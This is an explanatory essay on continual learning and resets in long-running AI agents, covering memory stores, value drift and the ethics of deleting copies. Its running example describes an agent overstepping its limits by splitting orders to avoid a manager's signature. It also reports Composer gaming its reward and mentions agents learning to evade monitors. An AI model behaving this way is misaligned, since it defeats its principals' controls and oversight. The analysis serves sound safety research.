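# Continual learning and resets in long-running AI agents: keeping experience while limiting value drift

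## What a long-running agent accumulates and what a reset removes

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that uses tools to pursue a goal, such as by sending emails, querying databases, running code or placing orders. Many agents stop after one task, but a long-running agent works for days, weeks or months and carries some state from one session to the next. This state makes the agent more useful, but can also move the agent's behaviour away from what its developers tested before release. One remedy is a reset, which returns the agent to an earlier state and discards some or all of what it has learned since.

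Suppose an industrial pump manufacturer hands its purchasing to such an agent. The agent asks suppliers for quotes, compares them, places orders and chases late deliveries. Company policy requires three quotes for every order and a manager's signature on anything above $10,000. After six months the agent is very good at the job. Its notes record that the gasket supplier takes nine days when it promises five, that one foundry gives a discount at the end of each quarter, and that invoices without a project code go unpaid for weeks. But it has also begun to get around company policy. It asks for only two quotes when the third would probably be higher, and it splits a $14,000 order into two of $7,000 so that no manager has to sign. It does this without being told to, and nobody has noticed because the parts arrive on time.

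### Where the experience sits

The purchasing agent is an instance, one running copy of a model, with its own context and possibly its own memory. Other firms may be running thousands of instances of the same model, but none has this agent's information about gaskets. The differences between this agent and the others can be stored in its context, a memory store, saved skills and tools, or the model's weights.

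The context is the text that the model has in view at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of its tool calls and any notes it has fetched. Everything that happens in a session goes into the context, but space is limited, and six months of supplier emails will not fit. The usual solution is compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the company's model, Claude, summarizes the older turns itself. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a compacted item that is opaque and not meant for people to interpret. With either method, the agent loses some detail about its past. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes an option in Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software, to warn a model to save content to memory before the summary replaces the original.

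A memory store holds notes, files or records that outlast a session and come back into later contexts. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents one in commercial use. Each session starts with a fresh context, and the agent uses its ordinary file tools to read and write the store as a directory of text files. A store can hold 10,000 memories, but the agent does not have to load them all at the start. Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains that the agent can fetch notes when the task calls for them. Several sessions can share a store, so a note from the purchasing agent such as "splitting orders avoids the signature delay" could reach the agent that books the firm's travel. The store can also change outside the agent's tasks. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, extracts patterns and reorganises the store, with or without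 a person checking the changes first.

Saved skills and tools are procedures that the agent has written down or turned into code. After a good week in February, the purchasing agent might save a script that requests quotes, ranks them and fills in the order form, then use it for every later order. If the script requests two quotes, every order gets two quotes, and the agent never has to reconsider that number. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adds the workflow to this list, meaning the sequence in which a system calls its models and tools, which some agents can now revise for themselves.

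The weights are the numbers inside the model that are set during training, and only further training changes them. They affect every word the model produces, but a manager can't read them to find out what the agent has learned about the foundry.

Teams that deploy agents mostly leave the model's weights unchanged. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems, between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights, and only one used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and is now about a year old. Also, 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, far less than an agent that handles purchasing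 for six months. Still, the commercial memory stores described above also keep text files around an unchanged model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the advantages of text memory: people can inspect it, trace a decision to a particular note, and use it with closed models whose parameters the customer can't change.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, is an exception. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how it trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs the updated model through a set of tests. If the results are good, it ships the new version, as often as every five hours. The training updates one shared model, so what Composer learns from one customer's sessions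 can affect everyone's.

### Continual learning and new models

Continual learning means that an agent changes in lasting ways through use after deployment. Any part of the agent can change, so the purchasing agent's notes are enough for it to qualify. Whether an agent learns continually is nearly a yes-or-no question, but how well it learns varies with how steadily the updates come, how much useful knowledge or skill it gains from each experience, and how much of its existing ability it loses. "Lasting" is also a loose term, since a context that survives for a whole three-month project serves much the same purpose as a permanent note.

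Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* that most earlier work on lifelong learning in language models dealt with shifting data, for example by repeated fine-tuning, and left out interaction with an environment. That literature focuses on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities, and loss of plasticity, in which the system stops being able to adapt to new tasks. Catastrophic forgetting destroys the earlier state as the system learns, whereas a reset keeps that state and undoes the later learning.

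Releasing a newly trained model is different, because the developer can choose the training data, test the finished model and then ship the same weights to everybody. The purchasing agent learns from whatever its suppliers and managers happen to do, and it does so after the tests. Shao and colleagues list this weaker control over the data as one way the problem differs from the safety of ordinary fine-tuning.

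Switching to a newer model doesn't reset an agent either. If the pump maker installs a newer model but keeps the old store attached, the new model will read the note about splitting orders just as the old one did. The switch can also break things that worked. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept older models running beside newer ones because their prompts and tests had been developed around the older models' behaviour. Composer falls between continual learning and a conventional model release, since its weights are updated from live use but each update is tested before release, as a new model would be.

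### Value drift and other ways of going wrong

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour during use that nobody decided on. If a purchasing manager tells the agent that two quotes are enough from now on, the resulting change in behaviour is not drift, because the manager decided on it. Value drift is drift in what the agent aims at or refuses to do.

Terms for drift vary between papers. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, use "goal drift" for a shift away from the original instructions caused by biases built up in memory, which is close to value drift as defined here. They reserve "semantic drift" for knowledge that degrades through repeated summarising. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses "semantic drift" for an agent's output moving away from the intent of its task, as when a financial analyst agent shifts from language about risk to language about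 opportunity. The paper's cases are projections, not observations. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) uses "value drift" for shifts in the value positions of simulated personas over a series of conversations.

A six-month-old agent can go wrong in plenty of ways that have nothing to do with its values. The purchasing agent could show all of these:

- Forgetting. In April the agent had it on record that the foundry wants a deposit. A compaction in May dropped the line, and the June order stalls.
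- Stale facts. The store still gives nine days for gaskets, which was right until the supplier moved its warehouse. Lam and colleagues keep this apart from fabricated memories, since the note was true when the agent wrote it.
- Falling skill. A supplier's website failed once in February, and the agent found a detour that downloads the whole catalogue to check one price. The detour went into its script and has stayed there. Lam and colleagues call this procedural drift, and their own example is a convoluted workaround for a simple call to another program.
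- Value drift. The agent has the $10,000 rule in its instructions, can state it correctly when someone asks, and arranges its orders so that the rule never applies.

Summaries can distort as well as omit. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a note that a user likes mildly spicy food becomes "loves very spicy food" after several rewrites. Similarly, a note that a supplier was "late twice during the port strike" could become "unreliable". An agent that then avoids a good supplier has a false belief, but its aims have not changed.

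These failures can look alike from the outside. An agent that stops asking for a third quote may have lost the rule in a compaction, or it may still have the rule in its context and be working around it. The obvious check is to put the rule back in the context. If the agent starts asking for a third quote again, it had probably just forgotten. If it doesn't, the case for value drift is weaker than it seems, because agents also fail to act on information in their context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents agents that act on an outdated version of a fact or constraint even though the current one is in their context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure within goal drift. The intention may be missing from later contexts, or it may still be present but the model has lost the link between the goal and the object the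 goal was about. Neither kind has to involve a change of aim.

The direction of the errors is probably a better sign of value drift. Plain forgetting should hurt the firm in different ways, with some orders late, some overpriced and some checked twice. The purchasing agent's lapses all lead to fewer checks and faster orders. This pattern isn't conclusive, because summaries that tend to leave out rules would also produce it.

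Why would lapses lean towards less checking in the first place? Shao and colleagues write the changeable parts of an agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W), for model, memory, tools and workflow. After each task an update function f takes the existing parts, the record τ of what the agent did and the feedback r, and returns new parts:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Designers try to choose f to maximise the sum of a utility u(τ, r) over all the tasks, where u usually measures performance. That sum doesn't include the firm's policy on signatures unless somebody adds it. If people thank the agent for prompt delivery and nobody complains about a missing signature, the updates will tend to keep whatever got the parts in on time. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with happy customers, and which starts to offer refunds nobody has asked for.

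Jackson and colleagues report a similar case in a live product. Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because its reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. The team caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. Nobody at the company chose this habit, and it raised the model's reward at the expense of the work, though whether it counts as a "value" is debatable.

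### Four kinds of reset

Developers save states of an agent as checkpoints, which they can restore or copy later. A tested checkpoint is one that has been through safety evaluation. A reset can restore all or part of a checkpoint, and the choice of which parts to restore matters a good deal.

| Reset | What it discards | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the context | The current conversation, tool results and any compacted summary | Memory store, saved skills and tools, weights |
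| Roll back memory | Notes and edits from after the chosen date | Weights, skills and tools saved elsewhere, and the context of any session still running |
| Restore weights | Whatever training has changed since the checkpoint | Context, memory store, saved skills and tools |
| Replace with a fresh copy | The instance's context, notes, home-made skills and tools, and any changes to its weights | The tested checkpoint, and everything outside the agent, such as past orders and emails |

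Clearing the context is routine. Every session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with a fresh context, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the user's written instructions and the agent's own notes carry over. Clearing the purchasing agent's context in this way would remove the conversation in which it first split an order, but leave the script and the note recommending the trick.

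Rolling back an agent's memory takes planning. The memory stores that Anthropic documents save a new version each time a memory changes, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that the log shows which agent and session a memory came from. But no single command restores an old version, so the operator has to retrieve it and write its content back. The system may also delete versions after 30 days, except for recent versions of memories that are still live. If the pump maker discovers the split orders in August and traces the habit to March, the notes as they stood in March may no longer exist unless somebody exported them.

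Restoring earlier weights has no effect on an agent whose weights never changed, and the figures from Pan and colleagues suggest that most agents are of this kind. It does matter for models like Composer. The company trains one model on data from all its users, so returning to an earlier version would remove what the model has since learned from every user.

Replacing the agent with a fresh copy removes the most, but if the operator attaches the old memory store to the new copy, the result is hardly different from clearing the context. Even without the old store, a replacement doesn't remove what the agent left in the accounts or the suppliers' inboxes, and a new copy that reads the old correspondence may pick up some of the old habits.

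Operators can do any of these resets at fixed intervals (a scheduled reset) or only when evidence of drift passes some threshold (a triggered reset). If the lessons are plain-language notes, someone could also delete the one bad note and keep the others, provided they can find it and the script doesn't repeat it.

The agent keeps the note about nine-day gaskets and the note about split orders in the same store, so a reset thorough enough to guarantee removing the second will also remove the first. Without a reset, the firm keeps an agent that knows its suppliers but whose aims nobody has tested since it started work.

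## The case for short-lived copies and regular resets

The argument for resets is older than today's language models. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) made it about whole brain emulations, hypothetical software models that would mimic a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. As with the purchasing agent, an emulation's owner could save it as a file, start any number of copies from it, and delete them.

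### Testing one mind and running many copies

Shulman's paper is mostly about what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. One advantage of such a group is that it could supply workers whose motives people can trust. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Someone saves an emulation at a particular moment. The file holds whatever motives, loyalties and dispositions the emulation had then.
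2. Testers put copies of the file through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly.
3. Every other copy starts with the same motives, so the results apply to it as well.
4. Once the copies are at work they have different experiences, which may change their values. The results then apply less and less.
5. Each copy therefore works only for a limited time, after which its owner deletes it and starts another from the same file.

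Step 4 is an assumption, though a common one. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* also predicts that an emulation will drift away from the original person unless someone takes countermeasures. Nobody can test this on human emulations because none exist.

Step 5 is appealing because it works even if we don't understand how experience changes an agent's values. It would be hard to work out which of six months of supplier emails led the purchasing agent to split orders. Restoring the January checkpoint removes the habit anyway, as long as the reset also covers the agent's notes and scripts.

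The argument depends mostly on step 2. A reset restores the tested state, including any faults the tests missed, and every copy shares those faults. If the January checkpoint already tended to put speed ahead of rules, a fresh copy will probably start splitting orders again as soon as it has to deal with a slow manager. Shulman also gives no estimate of how fast values change, so developers can't use the argument to decide whether a copy should run for an hour or a month.

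Shulman suggests that copies of a few saved minds could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with each copy replaced after a short period of work to prevent "ideological drift". Two states that distrust each other could also send joint inspection teams into each other's territory. They would regularly return the inspectors to a saved state, partly to erase what they had learned, so that neither state need fear it. Resets preserve the saved minds' values whether those values are good or bad, so the same staff could, as Shulman notes, enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

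### Taking a new snapshot for longer jobs

In a passage about productivity, Shulman notes that human output varies a great deal with tiredness and boredom, so an emulation's owner could save it at its peak and start a copy from that state for every short task. If a job takes a long time because the worker has to learn something first, the owner could let a copy learn it, take a new snapshot, and use copies of that snapshot to do the rest of the work in short pieces.

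Starting later copies from a new snapshot solves the productivity problem but undermines the argument about motives. The testers examined the original file, but the new snapshot also includes a period of experience, which can change values (step 4). Every later copy inherits whatever changed in that period, useful or not.

Suppose the pump maker resets its purchasing agent to the tested checkpoint every Friday. Every Monday the agent again relies on the gasket supplier's promise of five days, and the firm runs out of gaskets. The firm then lets one copy work for a month, saves it, and starts each later week from that snapshot. The agent now allows for the supplier's delays. But if it also learned during that month to avoid the signature by splitting orders, it starts every week with that habit. If a manager notices on Wednesday and tells the agent to stop, it will split orders again on Monday,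 because the reset discards the correction along with everything else from that week.

Further snapshots can make this worse. Suppose we could measure the distance between two sets of values, and one period of learning could move an agent by at most *d*. An agent that always restarts from the tested checkpoint stays within *d* of it. If each period instead starts from a snapshot taken at the end of the last one, the limit after *k* periods is *k* × *d*. After six monthly periods, the agent could be 6*d* from the checkpoint, even though no single copy ran for more than a month. If the six shifts each had size *d* but unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical distance would be about 2.4*d*. The purchasing agent's shifts probably wouldn't cancel, because every month it is under the same pressure to get parts in on time.

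The obvious fix is to test each new snapshot as thoroughly as the first. Cursor does some of this by testing each Composer update. The amount of testing then depends on how often the agent has to learn something new, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the tests.

Alternatively, the firm could restart from the original checkpoint every time and give each copy a written briefing from the copy before it. A page of notes carries much less than a snapshot, and a manager can read it, but it can still pass on the problem. If the old copy writes "place orders above $10,000 in two parts", the new copy has no experience of its own by which to judge that advice. A reset with a briefing is therefore safer than a new snapshot only if somebody checks the briefing or the new copy is willing to reject it.

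### Why an AI's goals might drift, and how to hold them steady

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could feasibly pursue the same goals for millions of years. They don't claim that this is likely or that anyone should want it. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

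People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. These changes probably helped our ancestors, but developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could build AIs without many of them. Damage to an AI's stored goals is also a minor worry, because digital error correction can preserve data almost perfectly. But error correction only ensures that the machine stores its data and runs its program correctly, and a correctly running program can still change its goals as it learns.

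An AI at work has to learn facts and adjust its heuristics. It could perhaps do this without changing its goals if they were stored in a separate component. But human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI's values are too, learning a better heuristic for buying gaskets might also slightly change its attitude to following rules.

Goals also depend on concepts, which can shift. If months of practice lead the purchasing agent to treat two deliveries of the same part as two orders, the $10,000 rule permits what it used to forbid, even though its wording hasn't changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think drift might turn out to be extremely rare, but their proposals are for an institution that can't be sure of this.

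One proposal for work that doesn't need much context is to reset the AI often to a thoroughly tested state. This gives it less time to drift and makes testing easier, since testers only have to cover short runs. If ten different things can happen at each step, a five-step run can go 100,000 ways and a ten-step run ten billion. Testers don't try every path, but a sample that covers the short runs fairly well will barely cover the long ones.

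They also say plainly that constantly resetting every system isn't compatible with acting competently in the world. For work that needs long experience they combine several other measures:

- Fresher copies supervise experienced ones. In research, for example, a copy that has thought about a problem for a long time needs the approval of copies that have spent much less time on it. The supervisors may not be able to judge every decision, but they can stop a catastrophic one.
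- For each new skill, experimenters look for the smallest change to a trusted system that produces it, and test the changed system before using it. This would repair the snapshot device, at considerable expense.
- Several systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question, and the majority decides.

The majority vote only helps against random drift. If each of three systems had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, at least two would have drifted only 2.8% of the time. But three purchasing agents that had all been thanked for prompt delivery for six months might well all split orders, and a vote among them would not reveal the drift.

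A harder problem is how a supervising copy with less experience can tell drift from learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs of drift. The experienced copy may want something that plainly contradicts the original values as written. A less-informed copy, given a short, accurate summary of what the experienced copy wants, may be confident that the other has broken a rule nobody ever wanted broken. Or the experienced copy's judgment may depend on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

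Asking a fresh copy of the purchasing agent to judge a summary of its successor's behavior works well for split orders. If the copy is told that its successor divides large orders so that managers don't have to sign, it should object at once. The method works less well for the foundry's deposit. A fresh copy told only that its successor pays one supplier in advance might also object, and it would be wrong. The copy's judgment depends heavily on who writes the summary and what they leave out, so the proposal is to brief several copies in different ways, let them comment on one another's briefings, and have them discuss the answer.

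These methods suit the institution in the paper better than an ordinary firm. The institution dominates the world militarily and economically, so it can use slow and expensive checks that a company with rivals might skip. The methods also block changes that people might want, such as changes of mind that come from reflection and from learning more about the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point this out, and add that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Similarly, an agent that always returns to its original values can't improve on them.

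### Tests before release and learning after it

Until recently, a released language model's weights stayed fixed, and whatever users put into the context was gone when the conversation ended. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (Knoche, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, because every conversation began from the same fixed point. On this view, developers used to get resets automatically, and part of the case for scheduled resets is that they preserve something continual learning would otherwise remove.

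*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes a "last-mover advantage" that safety measures have when a model's weights are fixed at release, because they are the last thing to shape the model. Safety measures lose this advantage once the agent learns on the job, since its work then continues to shape it. The post treats deployment as a further phase of training whose objective is to do well at whatever work the agent has. It compares this to the way people paid by the billable hour can become less honest about how they spend their time.

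*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at the continual learning conference CoLLAS, raises the same concern. It says that many existing evaluation and alignment methods assume a single static base model. Knoche adds that it is already hard to guarantee how a fixed model will behave on every input, and harder for one that keeps changing its own weights. In his example, a model reliably refuses a certain request, but after further learning it may describe that request to itself differently and may no longer refuse it. The purchasing agent's idea of what counts as one order could change in the same way.

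Knoche is writing about weights, which most deployed agents keep fixed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that the argument still applies, to a lesser degree, when all the learning is in text files. The post describes the risks as much more severe when updates are hard to read and can move an agent arbitrarily far from the tested checkpoint. It expresses cautious hope that tests before release will suffice for agents that learn through text and within limits.

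Text doesn't remove the difficulty, however. Before release, testers examine the model with an empty or invented memory store. Six months later, the model is working with thousands of notes that no tester has seen. The post credits the researcher Alex Mallen with the point that testers could invent a memory store of the right size, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real use. For example, the purchasing agent's note about splitting orders makes sense because a particular manager was slow to sign in March, and an invented store probably wouldn't include her. Developers could instead test working agents at intervals, which is expensive, or test without realistic memories and hope that the results carry over. A full reset avoids this choice by returning the agent to the state that testers examined.

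Resets would help with problems other than value drift. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from a model's training data. The post warns that a malicious user could teach it back to a learning agent one piece at a time, which is hard for a filter to catch. It also warns that an agent that sees how a monitor scores its actions would in effect be training to get past the monitor. Both problems depend on the agent remembering earlier sessions, so a reset that clears its memory would interrupt them.

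According to the post, companies may keep their most freely learning agents in-house and release snapshots to customers about as often as they can test them thoroughly. This approach adds the tests missing from Shulman's use of snapshots. It protects customers better than it protects the developer, whose own agent keeps learning between snapshots.

### Whether a reset wrongs the agent

If an instance has moral standing, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, replacing it may be a kind of death as well as a loss of useful experience. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds. They add that what harms an AI could be very different from what harms a person, but they don't take the question further.

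Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a fictional emulation called Emma. Her makers stage situations to reveal her values, erase her memory when she chooses badly, and adjust her until she chooses well. They also erase her memory regularly when she behaves, so that she can't form subversive plans. They roll her back to her most productive states, a practice for which Bradley and Saad cite Shulman. Her makers find that she does office work best when she believes she has just come back from a nice vacation. Bradley and Saad argue that this treatment wrongs Emma in at least ten ways, including destruction, deception and brainwashing.

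An emulation's makers might defend deleting her as self-defence, since an emulation with bad values could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad compare this to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could one day cause a catastrophe. They add that the makers created the danger themselves. The comparison applies more strongly to scheduled resets, which delete a copy before it has shown any sign of drift, than to triggered resets, which respond to something the copy has done.

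Shulman gives two replies, one about survival and one about consent. The first draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as lasting memories and intentions, and overlapping chains of them. On a view like this, deleting an emulation and starting a copy saved the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer the view that the traveller dies.

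The teletransporter is a poor match for a reset, as Shulman partly acknowledges. The traveller's copy remembers everything up to departure, but when the pump maker resets its agent on Friday, the new copy starts from the saved checkpoint and remembers nothing from the week. The new copy and the deleted one both started from that checkpoint, and the survey didn't cover copies related in this way. The drinking example is closer, but it is persuasive because only one night is missing. Losing six months of memories, plans and working relationships would disrupt the connections Parfit cared about much more.

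This disagreement affects how often to reset. If the harm lies in lost connections, and small losses hardly matter, then 26 weekly resets are better than one reset after six months. If every deletion is a death, the weekly schedule causes 26 deaths instead of one. Bradley and Saad allow that a person might survive having memories erased, but not the wholesale deletion of a copy. It is unclear which of these a language model's reset resembles, because the notes disappear while the same weights keep running in thousands of other instances.

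Shulman's other reply is that members of a superorganism would consent to deletion in advance, some because they expect to survive in the other copies and some because they care more about a cause than about themselves. He compares them to a soldier willing to die for her country many times over, provided that other copies take up her projects. Such workers would also be safer, since an emulation that feared deletion would prefer to escape.

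But the owner would choose to copy people who say yes. That alone doesn't make their consent worthless. A volunteer has consented in the ordinary sense if she held these views before anyone scanned her brain, understood the plan and could have refused. Shulman goes further, though, and suggests educational experiments on the copies to make them more willing. Bradley and Saad object that consent can't authorise the process that produces it, because the process has to come first. The experiments would also involve many copies that never came to agree. And if the owner keeps only the copies that agree, their agreement is no evidence that the arrangement is good for them.

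We take adults' consent seriously even though nobody chooses the upbringing that formed their values, but adults can change their minds. Bradley and Saad argue that even a being designed to welcome its treatment should have the chance to reflect on its values and revise them. They also note that consent at one time doesn't guarantee consent later. Regular resets make this problem acute, because if a copy agrees to deletion on Monday and objects on Friday, its owner can take the objection as evidence that its values have drifted, and so as a reason to delete it. The copy then has no way to withdraw its consent. Shulman's appeal to consent may therefore work for human volunteers who accept this condition beforehand, but it gives little support to resetting a language model, which had no earlier self that could have refused.

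This doesn't show that the purchasing agent has interests. For AI that doesn't copy a brain, Bradley and Saad claim only that highly capable near-term successors to current systems have a non-negligible probability of moral standing. Their example, Antony, keeps a lasting internal state and changes his own weights in response to feedback and reflection, and they count both features in favor of his having moral standing. Those features also make an agent harder to test in advance, so the safety case for resets and the moral case against them may be strongest for the same agents.

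Among other remedies, Bradley and Saad propose taxing the use of AI systems that show signs of moral standing in ways that would harm them if they had it. If resets counted as harm, the tax would give developers a reason to reset less often or to build agents without those signs. Keeping backups is a cheaper precaution, but Bradley and Saad doubt that it solves much, because someone has to decide when to make them, nothing ensures that they survive, and in Emma's case they would reduce wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation. Backups are easier for an agent whose experience consists of text files. The pump maker could archive the notes, scripts and model version before each reset, and later restart the agent it had replaced if it could still run the old model.

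## The case for letting agents keep their experience

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on his blog, the economist Robin Hanson argues that an owner who only runs brief copies of one central emulation could see much less innovation. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations into one mind. The copy with the best average performance across all the jobs may do each of them much worse than a specialist would.

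Suppose the pump maker's agents differ only in how many days of spare stock they keep. Ten days is best for gaskets, which often arrive late, and zero is best for steel plate, which is expensive to store. If a wrong setting costs the firm the square of the error in days, an agent that compromises on five days costs it 25 units on each part. Two specialists, each using the best setting for its part, would avoid that cost.

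### One template or many

Shulman's idea of taking a new snapshot after a period of learning answers part of this objection. The owner could train one copy on gaskets and another on steel, save both, and start later copies from whichever snapshot suits the job. In a note added to his post, Hanson similarly expects all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation. He thinks those copies would find it a bit easier to share values, but he sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

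Having many templates requires more testing. A firm that takes a new snapshot every month for each of 20 kinds of job would have 240 snapshots to test in a year, whereas Shulman's basic scheme had one file. Each new snapshot also saves only what the chosen copy has learned, so if another copy finds a better way to schedule deliveries, that method is lost unless somebody writes it down.

Hanson also doubts that it is easy to keep values the same, because values may not separate neatly from the rest of a large mind. He thinks Shulman pictures them as a small file that an owner could install in every part of a large system with almost no effort. When the parts of a system adapt to local circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences might take a lot of work.

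Workers also may not need the same values to cooperate. People with different values cooperate through property rights, contracts and trade, and Hanson expects emulations to need these anyway, if only to stop unrelated copies from robbing one another. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a payment system that adds up related orders and blocks any total above $10,000 until a manager signs. The agent could then keep its six months of experience, because splitting orders would no longer avoid the manager's approval. But such controls only stop tricks that somebody has thought of, and an experienced agent is better placed than a new one to find the next gap.

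In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson goes further and would let digital minds change their values in roughly the same ways and as much as humans would have changed theirs. He thinks human norms may be drifting away from what keeps societies going, with falling fertility as one result, and that stronger selection among digital minds might correct this. Strict control of AI out of fear of misalignment could hinder this correction. But the selection he describes works through subsistence wages, poverty, disease and war. It would favour any norms that help agents survive, which might include a purchasing agent's habit of avoiding approval signatures to get parts sooner.

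### Pooling what copies learn

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, takes nearly the opposite view of merging in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He expects that once AIs can learn on the job, copies in different jobs will combine what they learn, so that one AI is in effect learning every job in the world. He thinks this could quickly produce something like a superintelligence, even with no further improvement in algorithms.

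Hanson is describing minds that have already grown apart. Cursor avoids that problem by training a single shared Composer model. Text is even easier to combine, because an operator can put two agents' notes in the same store. If its notes specify which rule goes with which part, a language model can also keep a ten-day supply of gaskets and no steel plate, and doesn't have to compromise on five days.

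Reconciling conflicting notes is harder. One agent may have learned to pay the foundry in advance and another never to pay before delivery, and both may be right about their own suppliers. *Synergy* (2026) describes an agent that turns each finished task into a record containing the apparent intent, a short script and details of the model that did the work. The system merges near-duplicate records only if both their intents and their scripts are similar enough. The paper describes an experiment designed to test whether one agent's records give a different agent a better start. However, nobody filters the records by hand, so a script for splitting orders could be passed on with the rest.

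Insofar as pooling works, it weakens Hanson's objection to short-lived copies, because a copy can pass on what it learned before its owner deletes it. The pump maker would then need to keep only the notes and scripts, not the agent that wrote them. But this helps only if the valuable part of experience can be written down, and Patel thinks it mostly can't be.

### Workers who can't learn on the job

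Patel spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. He was impressed by the models, which he rated five out of ten on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, but they didn't improve with practice as his human editors had. He argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements, and less because of their raw intelligence.

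He compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student makes one attempt, and the teacher sends her away at the first mistake and writes instructions based on what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

This is a reset with a briefing, repeated after every mistake. The analogy is persuasive for skills that people can't put into words, but the purchasing agent could write down much of what it knows. An agent that has never had a late delivery from the supplier can follow the note "Allow nine days for gaskets" just as well as one that has. Knowing which sales reps' promises to believe might be harder to write down, as playing the saxophone is.

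Patel gives two examples from his own work. When he wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs, then improved once it had seen how he rewrote them, but the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Claude Code often undid an optimisation it had worked out with Patel, because the compacted summary left out the reason for it. The essay example better supports his point about unspoken knowledge. In the coding example, somebody could have written the reason down, so a better summary might have been enough.

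In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work. If AI progress stopped immediately, he thought, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that if models will soon learn on the job, it is pointless for developers to train them in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets, and that if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that the problem was important, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic about solving it.

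In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that models could transform the economy without continual learning, because people would build their work around what the models can do. This seems right for a lot of office work. Firms already keep supplier files so that a new buyer can take over, and a firm that resets its agent every week would have good reason to keep better ones. Keeping them takes effort and they won't capture everything, but they would give an agent that can't learn like a person something to start from after each reset.

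David Silver and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning, make a more ambitious case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI can't get far beyond human knowledge by learning from human data, because high-quality data is running out and doesn't contain theorems and technologies that are yet to be discovered. In their view, agents will have to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, in what they call streams of experience that continue for months or years.

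"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main example of learning from experience. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans and generated a hundred million more by working with a system that checks proofs. This shows how much a program can gain from trial and error, but not that one instance should stay in service for years, since developers can run this kind of practice before release and then test the finished program.

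The argument from long-term goals bears more directly on resets. Silver and Sutton imagine a health agent that follows someone's sleep and diet for months, and a science agent that runs experiments in search of a new material. Some steps towards such goals have no short-term benefit, or even do harm at first. The purchasing agent might pay a new foundry slightly too much in March in order to have a second source by August. If the firm resets the agent in April, the new copy may drop the foundry because it is expensive. A note about the plan would prevent this, but judging whether the plan was a good idea requires a record from March to August.

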